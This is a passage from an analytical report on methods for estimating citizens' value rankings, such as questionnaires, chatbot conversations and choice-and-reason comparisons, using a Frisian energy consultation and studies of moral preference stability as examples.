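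The main complaint about the questionnaire is that it measures general priorities. Schwartz left context out on purpose because he sees basic values as holding across situations, but he accepts that people's priorities in a particular situation may vary around their general ones. A resident who cares little for tradition may still want to keep the lake view she grew up with. The questionnaire also has no portrait of someone who wants public money well spent, though this mattered to many Frisian participants.

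Researchers can reword the instructions to ask about a particular setting, such as work or family. The organisers of a consultation could also write portraits for their own list of values. If they wrote three sentences for each of five values, residents would need only one or two minutes to respond. The organisers would first have to test whether the three sentences for each value measure the same thing.

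In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) set their questions in a concrete scenario. A participant reads about someone using an AI assistant for healthcare, education, writing or financial support from the public sector. She then rates, from −2 to 2, how much she agrees that the assistant should align with each of 56 values from Schwartz's work in that scenario. Each value comes with a short definition, and she can mark it "irrelevant" instead of rating it.

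The study had 112 participants from seven countries, 28 for each scenario. They often endorsed national security, which the language models in the study largely rejected. But these answers don't show how participants rank values for themselves. For example, many marked wealth or enjoying life as irrelevant because an AI is not human.

The study concludes that values differ between scenarios, but each participant saw only one. Some of the differences may therefore come from having different people in each group. Testing whether context changes a person's priorities would require asking the same person in several contexts.

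The format is still worth borrowing. A municipality could describe the choice of turbine sites and ask each resident how much each listed value matters to her in that choice. The "irrelevant" answer would be particularly useful because it separates a value she ranks low from one she thinks has nothing to do with turbines.

### Reusing an existing survey

Organisers who can't run a new survey may be able to use an old one. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, took answers from the European Values Study, a large survey programme, and turned them into value systems for 34 countries. Their definition refers to individuals, but here each "individual" is a whole country. They used two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and three questions:

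1. They took the share of people in a country who say religion is important in their lives. In the Netherlands this was 32%, so the country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness is 0.32, and its preference for permissiveness over religiosity is 0.68.
2. They took religious people's views on same-sex couples as parents and on divorce, scored from −1 to 1, as a measure of how far each serves religiosity.
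3. They took non-religious people's views on the same two subjects as the measure for permissiveness.

The table gives four of the countries. In the last two columns, the score from religious people comes first.

| Country | Preference for religiosity | Same-sex couples as parents | Divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.46 | 0.53 / 0.75 |
| Netherlands | 0.32 | 0.26 / 0.52 | 0.19 / 0.63 |
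| Croatia | 0.61 | −0.41 / −0.02 | −0.17 / 0.28 |
| Georgia | 0.94 | −0.71 / −0.60 | −0.50 / −0.32 |

This calculation assumes that anyone who finds religion important prefers it to permissiveness, though none of the three questions asked people to compare the two. The table gives some reason to doubt this assumption. Religious people in Denmark and the Netherlands have positive average scores on both subjects, so many of them apparently see no conflict between the two.

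The calculation also assumes that non-religious people's views represent permissiveness. In Georgia, non-religious people disapprove of both divorce and same-sex parents, so the calculation gives the nonsensical result that permissiveness is a reason to oppose divorce.

Finally, it treats the share of people holding a view as the strength of a preference. A country where a third of people put religion above everything gets the same 0.32 as one where everybody leans mildly towards permissiveness. A yes-or-no split applied to one person would give either 0 or 1.

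Lera-Leri and colleagues call this a simplified example, and it is adequate to illustrate their method. Estimating actual citizens' values would require each person's answers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scores individual respondents to the World Values Survey, a partner programme, on Schwartz's ten values and groups them into five types. The largest type, with high scores for stimulation and self-direction, makes up 37.1% of respondents, and the smallest about 10.5%. Countries contain these types in different proportions, so a country's average is a poor estimate of any one citizen's values.

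### A month of talking to a chatbot

A survey only collects answers to the questions its designers thought to ask. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether a language model could fill in the portrait questionnaire for people after reading their casual conversations. The 20 participants, recruited through personal and professional networks, had 15 cultural identities between them, but their average age was just under 23.

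Each participant talked for about a month with a chatbot called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The instructions given to Day were to chat like a good friend and bring up new topics, with no mention of values. The study required eight sessions of at least five minutes each. On average, participants sent 159 messages and spent 3.3 hours talking about things like work, family, games and dinner plans.

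Participants filled in the 57-item questionnaire. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same questions on that person's behalf, giving a reason for each answer. In an interview, participants compared two unlabelled charts, one from their own answers and one from the model's, and said which represented their values better. They then learned which chart was which and could read the model's reasons.

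The model's answer matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. For whole values, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. Yun and colleagues call these figures descriptive benchmarks, which is right for such a small sample.

Two people answering at random on a six-point scale would be within one point of each other 44% of the time. Weighted kappa is a stricter measure because it corrects for chance agreement. It was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41), and averaged only about 0.25 over the 19 values. For the freedom to develop one's own ideas, the model was within one point 74.6% of the time, but kappa was 0.01. That can happen when nearly everyone rates a value highly, because a model can then come close by predicting a high rating for everyone.

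The correlation of 0.58 may have the same problem, because if most young people rate helping their friends above dominating others, a fixed profile of a typical student would also correlate with their answers. The model should have to outperform such a profile before its correlation counts as evidence that it can infer an individual's values. The published percentages also fit 63 answers per value, which would mean 21 people instead of 20, so the comparison may include an extra set of answers.

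In the blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the chart based on their own answers. Some of the other five had good reasons for choosing the model's chart. One woman had misread several questions that the model had interpreted correctly, and another said that Koreans like her tend to pick answers in the middle. So a difference between the charts doesn't always mean the model was wrong. *Value Portrait* (2025) treats people's questionnaire scores as their true values but concedes that people may lack self-awareness. That is probably the best standard available, though it can't show when a model's estimate of someone's values is more accurate than her own.

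### What the model missed

The model did worst when a topic had never come up, because it treated the omission as a lack of interest. One man rated the security and stability of his country at 5, but the model gave it 2 because he hadn't talked about it. Another participant, whose conversations were largely about schoolwork, noticed that the model ranked technology and mathematics above everything else.

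The model sometimes failed to use relevant evidence. It rated caring for nature at 2 for a man who had rated it 6 and who thought his remarks about meditation should have been a clue. In other cases it gave too much weight to a detail. It rated one man's interest in wealth at 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab, but he had rated it 5. It rated avoiding shame at 6 for a woman, with 95% confidence, because she had joked about being embarrassed to exist. She had rated it 3 and said she didn't really care what others thought of her.

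But the model could also connect scattered remarks. It rated national security a 5 for one man, matching his own rating, although they had never discussed the subject. It based this on his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school.

Across participants, the model overstated self-direction and understated tradition and power. Language models that labelled Russian texts also leaned towards openness to change, so averaging over more people won't remove this error. Only 6.3% of the topics in the chats concerned culture, which may have made the model understate tradition more.

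A model that fills in a questionnaire should therefore be able to answer "unknown" and should have to quote the messages that support every other answer. The man who cared about his country's stability would then have had a gap in his chart instead of a low score.

Yun and colleagues also tested both kinds of profile on new questions. Versions of the model answered as the participant might, and participants rated the answers from 1 to 6 without knowing their source. On personal questions that participants had written themselves, answers based on the chats averaged 4.83 and answers based on the questionnaire 4.62. Answers based on random values still averaged 3.70, probably because they were pleasant and vague. On a question about wealth, answers based on the questionnaire scored slightly higher than those based on the chats, at 4.85 against 4.80.

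The questionnaire, which took a few minutes, did nearly as well as a month of chats. The chats' small lead may come from style rather than a better estimate of people's values, because participants judged both opinion and style, and the model had learned from the chats how they write. The ratings also measure whether an answer sounds right to the participant. A municipality would want to know which profile better predicts what someone later chooses, which the study didn't test.

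### Persuaded by the explanation

The explanations changed some participants' minds about their own answers. The model had missed one man's concern for his country's stability. When he read in the explanation that he didn't really think about such things, he agreed, saying, "I just don't think about it." That may be true, but people can value their country's stability without thinking about it, especially if they have always had it.

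He later wondered whether the model had picked up what he really believed rather than what he wanted. Another man read the model's reasoning and decided he had misunderstood some questions. A woman who had rated caring for nature at 5 saw the model's 2 and admitted she was "not doing much to contribute to the cause", but said she still cared about nature a lot. The model's low score may reflect what she does more than what she values.

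Some of these changes are corrections, but others may be mistakes that the model's explanations led people to make. Yun and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over one's own. After the study, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values, and 17 worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles. A fluent explanation is hard to dispute because it uses the person's own words as evidence, and she may not remember things she said on other days that would count against it.

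Yun and colleagues suggest making such explanations easier to resist. A system could give reasons for and against its conclusion, show how uncertain it is, link to the messages it used, and ask for the person's view before showing its conclusion. Asking first seems the most useful, since it at least preserves an answer that the explanation hasn't influenced.

### Choosing between them

A questionnaire takes far less effort than talking to a chatbot for hours. At eight minutes each, the 1,376 Frisian participants would have spent about 183 hours in total on a questionnaire, compared with about 4,500 hours if each had talked to a chatbot for 3.3 hours. Some versions of the questionnaire have only 10 or 20 questions. A conversation about the energy decision could be much shorter than Day's, and would probably reveal more about that decision than a month of small talk.

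The advantage of a conversation over a questionnaire is that it allows follow-up questions. If a resident says that the landscape matters to her, a chatbot can ask whether she means the view from her house or the birds on the lake. A questionnaire can describe the decision just as well, but both meanings produce the same answer unless its designers anticipated the difference.

A questionnaire asks about every value on its list and no others, while a conversation can reveal unlisted values but may miss some listed ones. A chatbot could track which listed values haven't come up and ask about them before the conversation ends, though it would then sound more like a survey than a friend.

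Both questionnaires and conversations can steer people. One participant hesitated over a sentence about a secure and stable country because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican. A questionnaire's wording is fixed, however, so researchers can give half the respondents a different wording and measure the difference. A chatbot's influence is much harder to measure because it words things differently for each person. The experiment with the ethics-coach chatbot found that such influence can last.

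Most consultations should therefore start with a short questionnaire about the decision, then offer a conversation to residents who want to explain or correct their answers. If someone changes an answer during the conversation, the organisers should keep both versions and what the chatbot said in between.

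## Asking people again when the evidence conflicts

Talking to every resident is expensive, so the organisers have to decide whom to ask and what to ask them. Good people to ask are those whose choices and reasons suggest different rankings. For example, one invented resident from the section on choices and reasons gave 70 points to storage, because villages could share a battery, and 30 to a few large sites, to spare the landscape. Cooperation ranks joint first based on her reasons but joint last based on her points, because the value-option matrix has a zero for cooperation under both of her options.

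### Four causes and four questions

Liscio and colleagues (2024) distinguish mistakes in the estimate from real inconsistencies in what a person chose and wrote. The mistakes can arise in several places, so there are at least four possible causes. The table shows how each could apply to this resident.

| Cause | What may have happened | Question to her | What to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled text | She meant that one shared battery costs less than ten small ones | "What did you have in mind when you wrote about sharing a battery?" | The label |
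| Wrong link between value and option | She expects storage to bring the villages together, but the matrix has a zero there | "What would change in your village if the municipality chose storage?" | Her copy of the matrix |
| Missing value | She mainly wants electricity during power cuts, which no listed value covers | "Did anything else matter to you here?" | The value list |
| Real gap between values and choice | She cares most about cooperation, but the residents' option would take up her evenings | "Which option would do most for cooperation, and what spoke for and against it?" | Nothing, unless she wants to change her points or her reason |

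The question about the text should come first, because a wrong label can make the evidence appear to conflict when it doesn't. A program that doesn't ask the person has to guess what caused the conflict. The MC method, for example, always assumes that the matrix is wrong.

Both sources can be useful even when the gap between them is real. In the chatbot study by Yun and colleagues, several participants said that surveys capture what people aspire to, while chats capture whatever evidence comes up. A resident's reason and her points may differ in a similar way, and a municipality might want to know both.

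For Amber, the imagined participant in the debate on COVID-19 rules, the discrepancy is instead between her estimated ranking of values and society's. Liscio and colleagues suggested in 2023 that her software agent could show her which values it had found in her arguments. If she had contributed too little for a good estimate, the agent could ask why she upvoted a particular proposal. She and the agent could then take the problem to other stakeholders, who might add a value to the list or have the classifier adjusted for a minority language. The researchers insist that people take part in such changes, but accept that Amber may still differ from society afterward.

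A conflict within the evidence about one person is a fairer reason to ask again than disagreement with the majority, which is not evidence of an error. If agents questioned only people like Amber, they would correct mistakes about dissenters but not about anyone else, and dissenters would face more pressure to reconsider.

### Measuring the conflict

The Kemeny distance counts how much two rankings disagree. For a ranking based on choices, $R_C$, and one based on reasons, $R_M$, it is

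$$d_K(R_C, R_M) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|x^{C}_{jk} - x^{M}_{jk}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of values, and $x_{jk}$ is 1 if the ranking puts value $j$ above value $k$, −1 if it puts $j$ below $k$, and 0 if it ties them. The sum is halved because it counts every pair twice. Each pair then adds 2 to the distance if the two rankings order it in opposite ways, 1 if only one of them ties it, and 0 if they agree. Five values form ten pairs, so the distance ranges from 0 to 20.

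For the resident who divided her points 60–40 between the municipality's option and the residents' option, the ranking from her choices ties all five values. The ranking from her reasons ties leadership and self-determination at the top and the other three values below them. Both rankings tie the top two values with each other and the lower three with one another, so they agree on those four pairs. The remaining 2 × 3 = 6 pairs are tied in one ranking and ordered in the other, so the distance between the rankings is 6.

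For the resident with the shared battery, the distance is 10. Her two rankings put two pairs in opposite orders, which adds 4, and six other pairs are tied in only one ranking, which adds 6.

### The disambiguation strategy

Liscio and colleagues used this distance in 2024 to decide whom to ask. Their disambiguation strategy is a form of active learning, which means choosing the next questions so that a model improves quickly:

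1. A classifier learns from a small group's labelled reasons and labels everyone else's.
2. The program estimates two rankings for each remaining person, one from her points and one from her labelled reasons.
3. It asks the people with the largest distances between the two whether it has labelled their reasons correctly.
4. It adds the corrected labels to the training data, retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

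The idea is that the largest distances show where the worst mistakes are, and that a better classifier then improves the rankings of people who have not been asked.

The researchers tested the strategy on the Frisian data after the consultation had ended, so they used the annotators' labels in place of residents' answers. They started with 10% of the available participants, about 80 people, and added 39 in each round. They used ten-fold cross-validation, repeating the experiment with a different tenth of the data held out for testing each time. They compared the strategy with picking participants at random and with uncertainty sampling, which selects the reasons whose labels the classifier predicts with the least confidence.

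The strategy did no better than either alternative. With all three, the classifier came close to its best score after training on roughly 30% of the reasons. At about 15%, uncertainty sampling led to slightly worse rankings than the other two, but the difference was too small to support a conclusion. Random selection could therefore spare a municipality most of the labelling work.

### Why it did no better than chance

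The strategy tended to select people who had written little. If someone's reasons mention none of the five values, the ranking inferred from those reasons is a five-way tie. If her points put the values in a strict order, each of the ten pairs adds 1, and her distance is 10. The resident with the shared battery, whose evidence does conflict, also has a distance of 10, so the measure can't distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence.

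Asking people who wrote little also does little to train the classifier. The strategy needed six rounds to collect about as many reasons as the others did in five, so it would have required contacting more people for the same result.

The rankings from choices and from reasons were also far apart even with the annotators' own labels, with an average distance of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 3.5. Most of this disagreement probably comes from the different ways the two methods rank cost-effectiveness and unmentioned values, so correcting labels could not remove it.

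Label errors on their own had a smaller effect. Liscio and colleagues trained a classifier on all the data, then used the combined method to compute rankings from its labels and from the annotators' labels. The two sets of rankings differed by an average distance of 1.88, a little less than one reversed pair. The standard deviation was 2.88, so some residents' rankings must have changed much more. The classifier seems to have labelled the same reasons it was trained on. If so, errors on new residents' texts would move the rankings further.

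The experiment measured only the benefit to people who had not been asked. When a resident corrects her own labels, her ranking improves at once, but the experiment didn't count that improvement. The null result is therefore a reason not to use the strategy to train a classifier, but it is weak evidence about whether asking helps the person asked.

These two purposes call for different ways of selecting people. To train the classifier, organisers can pick people at random, which also avoids building it on outliers. To correct individual rankings, they could count only the pairs of values that a person ranks one way in their choices and the opposite way in their reasons. The silent resident would then score 0 and the resident with the battery 2. Nobody has tested this measure. Liscio and colleagues suggest selecting other people, such as those with the most ties or the most unusual division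 of points.

Inconsistent answers can also undermine active methods, which use earlier answers to choose later questions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who compared up to 50 pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. When these people changed their preferences partway through, a good active method recovered well if the cases had five features. With ten features and a late change, both active methods tested often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen later questions using outdated answers. They also lost most of their advantage when the program's model of how people decide was badly wrong, which is a real risk with a matrix of ones and zeros.

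Real people sometimes change their answers to the same question. In a kidney study that Keswani and colleagues cite, participants saw the same six comparisons in each of ten daily sessions. On some of these, 10–18% of answers differed from the participant's usual choice. A single inconsistent answer is therefore weak evidence of a conflict in someone's values.

### Questions in the ultimatum game

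Better-designed questions can greatly improve estimates of a person's values when the person is consistent. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, here 1,000, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the other rejects it, both get nothing. The proposers were simulated agents with two values, wealth and fairness, and a norm, which was their impression of what other players would accept. One number described how much more each agent cared about wealth than fairness, and another described how much weight it gave its values compared with the norm.

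Agents with different values can make the same demand. Suppose one agent's values favour keeping 700 and the norm is 500. If the agent gives the two equal weight, it demands 600. Another agent ignores the norm and also demands 600, because its values favour that amount. An observer can't tell them apart until the norm changes. If the norm rises to 600, the first agent demands 650 and the second still demands 600.

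After watching ten rounds, the estimating program found a single best pair of numbers in 57.4% of cases. It then tried two ways of resolving the rest. In the first, it played on as the other player and accepted or rejected demands to shift the agent's impression of the norm. This raised the share to 86.7% but took 8.2 extra rounds on average. In the second, it asked what the agent would have demanded next if the other player had accepted an earlier proposal instead of rejecting it, or the reverse. This raised the share to 83.5% with only 1.8 extra questions.

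The agents were unrealistically easy to question because they followed a fixed rule already available to the program and could answer hypothetical questions perfectly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it very hard to imagine an earlier round going differently. Even with these agents, some ambiguity remained.

The hypothetical question is still a good model for a consultation, as long as it changes one thing at a time. Organisers could ask the resident with the battery how she would divide her points if each village had to have its own battery. If she still gave storage 70 points, sharing was probably not her main reason.

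### Does reflection reveal a ranking or create one?

All these methods treat the person's answer as correct. This makes sense if she already had a ranking and the question helped her see it. But she may have formed the ranking while answering. The 2023 framework allows for both possibilities.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) provides evidence for construction. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. They then used a hidden paper slip to reverse two of the statements, and asked participants to read out and explain their answers. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants missed about a third of the reversals even when their original answer was at either end of the scale.

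Accepting a reversed answer may even change what people want. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier experiments in which people came to like an option more after researchers falsely told them they had chosen it.

These results don't show that people have no values. Participants noticed nearly half of the reversals, and someone can misjudge a statement about surveillance while still caring about privacy. Keswani and colleagues similarly distinguish values, which they take to be fairly stable, from the judgements in which people apply them. Experience with an issue may also help people notice reversals. In Hall and colleagues' study, politically active participants were better at spotting reversals in statements about current issues than in statements of abstract principles. Frisian residents probably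 already have a view of the landscape, but they are less likely to have already ranked leadership against cooperation.

Medicine has tested structured reflection most thoroughly. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) combined randomised trials of exercises that help patients work out what matters to them in a health decision. The exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by about four percentage points. This modest benefit is compatible with both views, since a patient's choice can come to fit her values either because she understood them better or because she adjusted them to the choice she was about to make.

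Asking people whether they feel clearer about their values doesn't help much either. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) tested trade-off questions that adapt to earlier answers. The questions improved the fit between patients' values and choices, but patients did not feel any clearer about their values.

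If reflection partly creates the ranking, there may be no earlier ranking for the estimate to match. The organisers should then describe the result as what residents think after reflection. The quality of the questions also matters more, because the questions help produce the ranking.

This is a particular worry when an AI system asks them. *Full-Stack Alignment* lists how to tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers criteria for classifying conversations. A changed value counts as distorted if the user later feels the AI talked her into it, and as refined if it fits her deeper commitments. The criteria are sensible but will miss many cases, because they depend on the user noticing the influence, and most people in the park missed at least one reversal of their own answers.

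### Questions that don't lead

The 2023 framework recommends asking what motivated a specific choice rather than asking about general priorities. The question also must not suggest an answer. Saying "You wrote about cooperation, but storage doesn't serve cooperation" presents the matrix as fact and invites the resident to revise her explanation to make it consistent. It is better to show her the points and the sentence she wrote, and ask what she had in mind.

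A resident should answer in her own words before she sees any value names. The organisers can then show her these names in random order and let her choose several values, none, or "I don't know". If they ask her to compare two values, "equally important" should be an option, and half of the residents should see the pair in the opposite order.

The disambiguation strategy is to ask people whether a label is correct. This is quick but risky, because if people defend the opposite of their own answer, they will probably also accept a plausible label that is wrong. Asking them to choose the label themselves avoids this. A pilot could measure the problem by including some deliberately wrong labels and counting how many people correct them. The researchers would then tell everyone about the wrong labels afterwards.

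The organisers should also put the same questions to some residents whose choices and reasons agree. Suppose 40% of the residents whose choices and reasons conflict change their ranking after the questions, and 30% of the others do. Most of the changes would then have little to do with the conflict, and the organisers should suspect that the questions or ordinary wavering caused them.

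## Testing whether the estimates can be relied on

Nobody can directly observe what a resident values, so even after asking her again, the organisers can't compare her estimated ranking with her real one. Researchers have instead used four standards: an outside judge's reading of the same evidence, the person's own endorsement, choices the method has not seen, and the person's answers when someone repeats the question. An estimate can do well by one standard and badly by another.

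### Four standards of correctness

Liscio and colleagues relied on two outside judges for the Frisian rankings, but the judges often disagreed. Judges are useful when nobody can reach the residents after a consultation ends, and they will notice if a program misreads a plain sentence. But a judge can't see what a resident left out of her text, such as a worry about the price of her house.

The resident herself knows about the house. In both the chatbot study by Yun and colleagues and the moral graph study, participants judged how well the results represented them. But people also accept descriptions that aren't theirs, as the participants in the park did when they defended reversed answers. A stricter test would show each resident her own estimated ranking beside a random neighbour's, without saying which is which. If residents picked the neighbour's almost as often as their own, their approval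 would be weak evidence that the rankings are accurate.

Researchers can also hold back some of a person's choices, estimate her values from the rest and check how well those estimates predict the missing choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues did this with 20% of each participant's choices between kidney patients in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). This test is the most relevant one if a system will use the estimates to anticipate what people want. But wrong weights can predict well, as they did for the simulated driver who cared nothing about sustainability.

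A model can also score highly because nearly everyone agrees on the test cases, so a model of one person should at least predict that person's choices better than a model of people in general does. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) reports that individual models predicted better than group models in two datasets. In Súdwest-Fryslân, each resident divided her points only once, so the organisers would need a second decision from each resident to test a model's predictions.

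Asking residents the same questions again shows whether they have stable value rankings to estimate. It can miss repeated mistakes, such as a resident misunderstanding a question the same way both times. An estimation method can also be perfectly consistent and still wrong. For example, the method that uses only choices ranks cost-effectiveness first, or joint first, for every Frisian resident every time.

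The standards can conflict even for the same person, since a model can predict her choices well but fit her own account of them poorly. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who had finished all five sessions how much each patient feature had influenced their choices. They compared these scores with the importance a model had learned from the choices. The two differed most for people who gave the most stable answers, including the group whose choices were easiest to predict. These people relied on few features but named more as relevant. The difference between the groups was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when participants ranked the features instead of scoring them.

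### How often people repeat their own choices

The kidney studies are also this report's main evidence on stability. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, based on features such as the years of life each patient would gain and how many people depended on them. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with up to ten sessions over two weeks. The 2025 study by Keswani and colleagues had up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average.

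Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which were the same every time. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features so that participants would be less likely to recognise these six. The table shows how often participants gave their usual answer, the one they gave most often to that comparison.

| Study | People analysed | Easier comparisons | Harder comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
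| Boerstler and colleagues, first study | 19 of 30 | 99.0–99.5% | 89.7–95.3% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | 52 of 82 | 99.0–99.6% | 85.8–87.9% |
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 of 1,410 | 80–94% across all six | 80–94% across all six |

The 10–18% range for changed answers given earlier comes from the 2024 paper's abstract, but the highest figure in its results is about 14%. These percentages also make people's answers seem more stable than they are, because the stability measure can't fall below 50%. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would appear about 62% stable over ten presentations and 66% stable over six.

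People wavered mostly when their own weights scored the two patients about equally. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, their unusual answers also took longer (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one comparison, for example), so haste probably wasn't the cause. This makes estimating weights harder, because the close cases are the informative ones, and you can learn little about a person's weights from a choice that almost any weights would produce.

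Instability also limits how well any method can predict. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, a program that knows all her usual answers will still be wrong 14% of the time. A single earlier answer is a worse guide, because it matches a later one only when both are usual or both are unusual, which happens 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%, of the time. So an error rate of 20% may be poor for a person who always gives the same answer but close to the best possible for one who doesn't. In the 2025 study, models fitted to individuals were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable one. A better model could not remove all of that gap, because some of it comes from people changing their answers.

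Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. The comparison is uneven because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and were therefore rougher. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without mistakes, models from different sessions still agreed only 88.6% of the time. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same person could therefore come from having too few answers per session.

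These studies followed people for days rather than years. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, people who finished all five sessions took just over eight days on average. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, but the correlation between time gap and agreement was weak (−0.12). Participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients, and many of them, perhaps the less careful ones, dropped out. The studies also measured judgements, which can vary while the values behind them stay the same.

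### A change of mind or a slip

The reason an answer changed matters. In the 2025 study, people with stable answers relied increasingly on their favourite feature as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and also need people's reasons.

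Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, collected such reasons in interviews with 20 Americans. Four changed their opinions while explaining them. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but then used them in a difficult comparison as a sign of the patient's quality of life. That looks like a real change of mind, so an estimate of the participant's values should reflect it. If another participant had chosen a different patient when the same comparison was repeated and could give no reason, it would be safer to treat the difference as noise and ask a third time.

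Organisers could use the same design at little cost by inviting a few hundred residents to divide their points again two weeks later and asking those who divided them very differently what had changed. Some of the options should be ones these residents find hard to choose between, since people repeat easy choices almost perfectly.

### Whether the ranking changes with context

Some interview participants also said that a patient's dependants matter only if they are young, so the importance of one feature depended on another. Another participant reported giving more weight to waiting time in one comparison because the two patients were more alike in other ways. Keswani and colleagues count this as context-dependent importance too, but fixed weights would have much the same effect, because even a small consideration decides the case when the others nearly cancel out.

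These are also features of patients, not values. Tzeng and Dignum argue that the values people show in their behaviour vary with context, but they offer examples rather than data. The ValueCompass study doesn't provide such data either, because different people answered for each scenario.

To test directly whether context changes how people rank values, the organisers could ask the same residents to rank the same values for two decisions, such as energy and housing, and then repeat the energy question. Suppose 25% of the pairs of values changed order between energy and housing, and 15% changed order between the two energy rankings. Context would then explain only about ten percentage points of the change. Without the repeated question, the organisers would mistake the residents' ordinary wavering for an effect of context.

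### A threshold that changes the ranking

A person's ranking can also change when an analyst picks a different setting, even if the person's answers stay the same. One such setting is the minimum number of reasons required for a link in the value-option matrix, which the paper set at 20. In Liscio and colleagues' example, a person gave the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. The table shows this person's scores from choices alone at four thresholds. The scores at the threshold of 20 come from the paper, and the others are new calculations from its published label counts.

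| Value | At least 10 reasons | At least 20 | At least 30 | At least 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Leadership | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 100 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| Self-determination | 50 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

Nature and leadership change places when the threshold rises from 20 to 30 reasons. The annotators found nature in 29 reasons for the residents' option and 27 for storage, so nature loses its links to both. This person gave storage no points, so only the loss of the link to the residents' option lowers nature's score, from 70 to 50, which puts it below leadership at 60. If the annotators had found nature in one more reason for the residents' option, the order would have stayed the same. At a threshold of 40, cooperation drops from second place to fourth.

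Cost-effectiveness comes first at every threshold, although it ties with two other values at a threshold of 10. This isn't good evidence that the person cares most about cost, since cost-effectiveness would come first with anybody's points. A sensitivity check can show that a result depends on an arbitrary setting, but a result that passes the check may still be wrong.

Besides varying the threshold, organisers can compare estimation methods, leave out one of the person's reasons at a time, or randomly change labels at the classifier's error rate. After a few hundred such runs, they can count how often each pair of values stays in the same order.

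### Ties, ranges and missing evidence

A single ranking hides these differences, so the person's record should show them pair by pair. Three cases need different labels:

- **A tie** means that there is evidence about both values and it puts them level, for instance because she said they matter equally. A system can then favour either.
- **A range** means that there is evidence but the order depends on the analyst's settings. In the example, leadership lies anywhere from second to fourth place.
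- **"Not enough evidence"** means that she never mentioned either value and her choices don't separate them. The remedy is to ask her, since a more elaborate calculation can't supply the missing answer.

An incomplete record is often enough to choose between two plans. The person in the example ranks cooperation above self-determination at all four thresholds, so the choice of threshold doesn't matter when the plans differ only on these values. If the plans differ on nature and leadership, the system should ask the person. A system that uses weights can try every set of weights that fits the person's behaviour about equally well and check whether the same option comes out best under all of them.

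A method that can return "not enough evidence" is harder to score, because it could look accurate by skipping difficult pairs of values. Researchers should therefore report how many pairs it ordered as well as how many it got right. A method that orders only three in ten pairs and gets 90% of those right may be less useful than one that orders every pair and gets 75% right.

### Values that resist a ranking

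More evidence won't always produce a complete ranking. Suppose a resident can't choose between a plan that keeps her view of the lake and one that gives her village its own energy supply. If the plans are equally good to her, she should choose the view once it comes with €20 off her yearly bill, but she may still be unable to choose. The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options, where neither is better and they aren't equally good. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that people can still compare such options, which she describes as "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. On both views, a ranking that can only put one plan higher or tie them misdescribes how the resident values them.

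She may also not know what she prefers yet. Six of the 20 people in the kidney interviews were unsure of some of their judgements, and a few wanted to know more about the patients first. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some people who wavered over close cases may have been indifferent between the two patients. The bonus helps to test this, because people who are indifferent should choose the same patient almost every time once that patient has a slight advantage. People who keep wavering are probably unsure or unable to compare the two.

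Liscio and colleagues say that they use partially ordered preferences, in answer to critics who think reward functions model human values poorly. But their definition of a ranking leaves no room for incomparable values. They chose it because incomplete rankings are hard to combine fairly, a problem that arises only when someone combines the rankings of many people. Organisers could use each person's incomplete ranking when talking to her and fill the gaps only for the collective result. They would have to explain how they filled the gaps and adapt the Kemeny distance, which has no separate code for a pair that someone can't compare.

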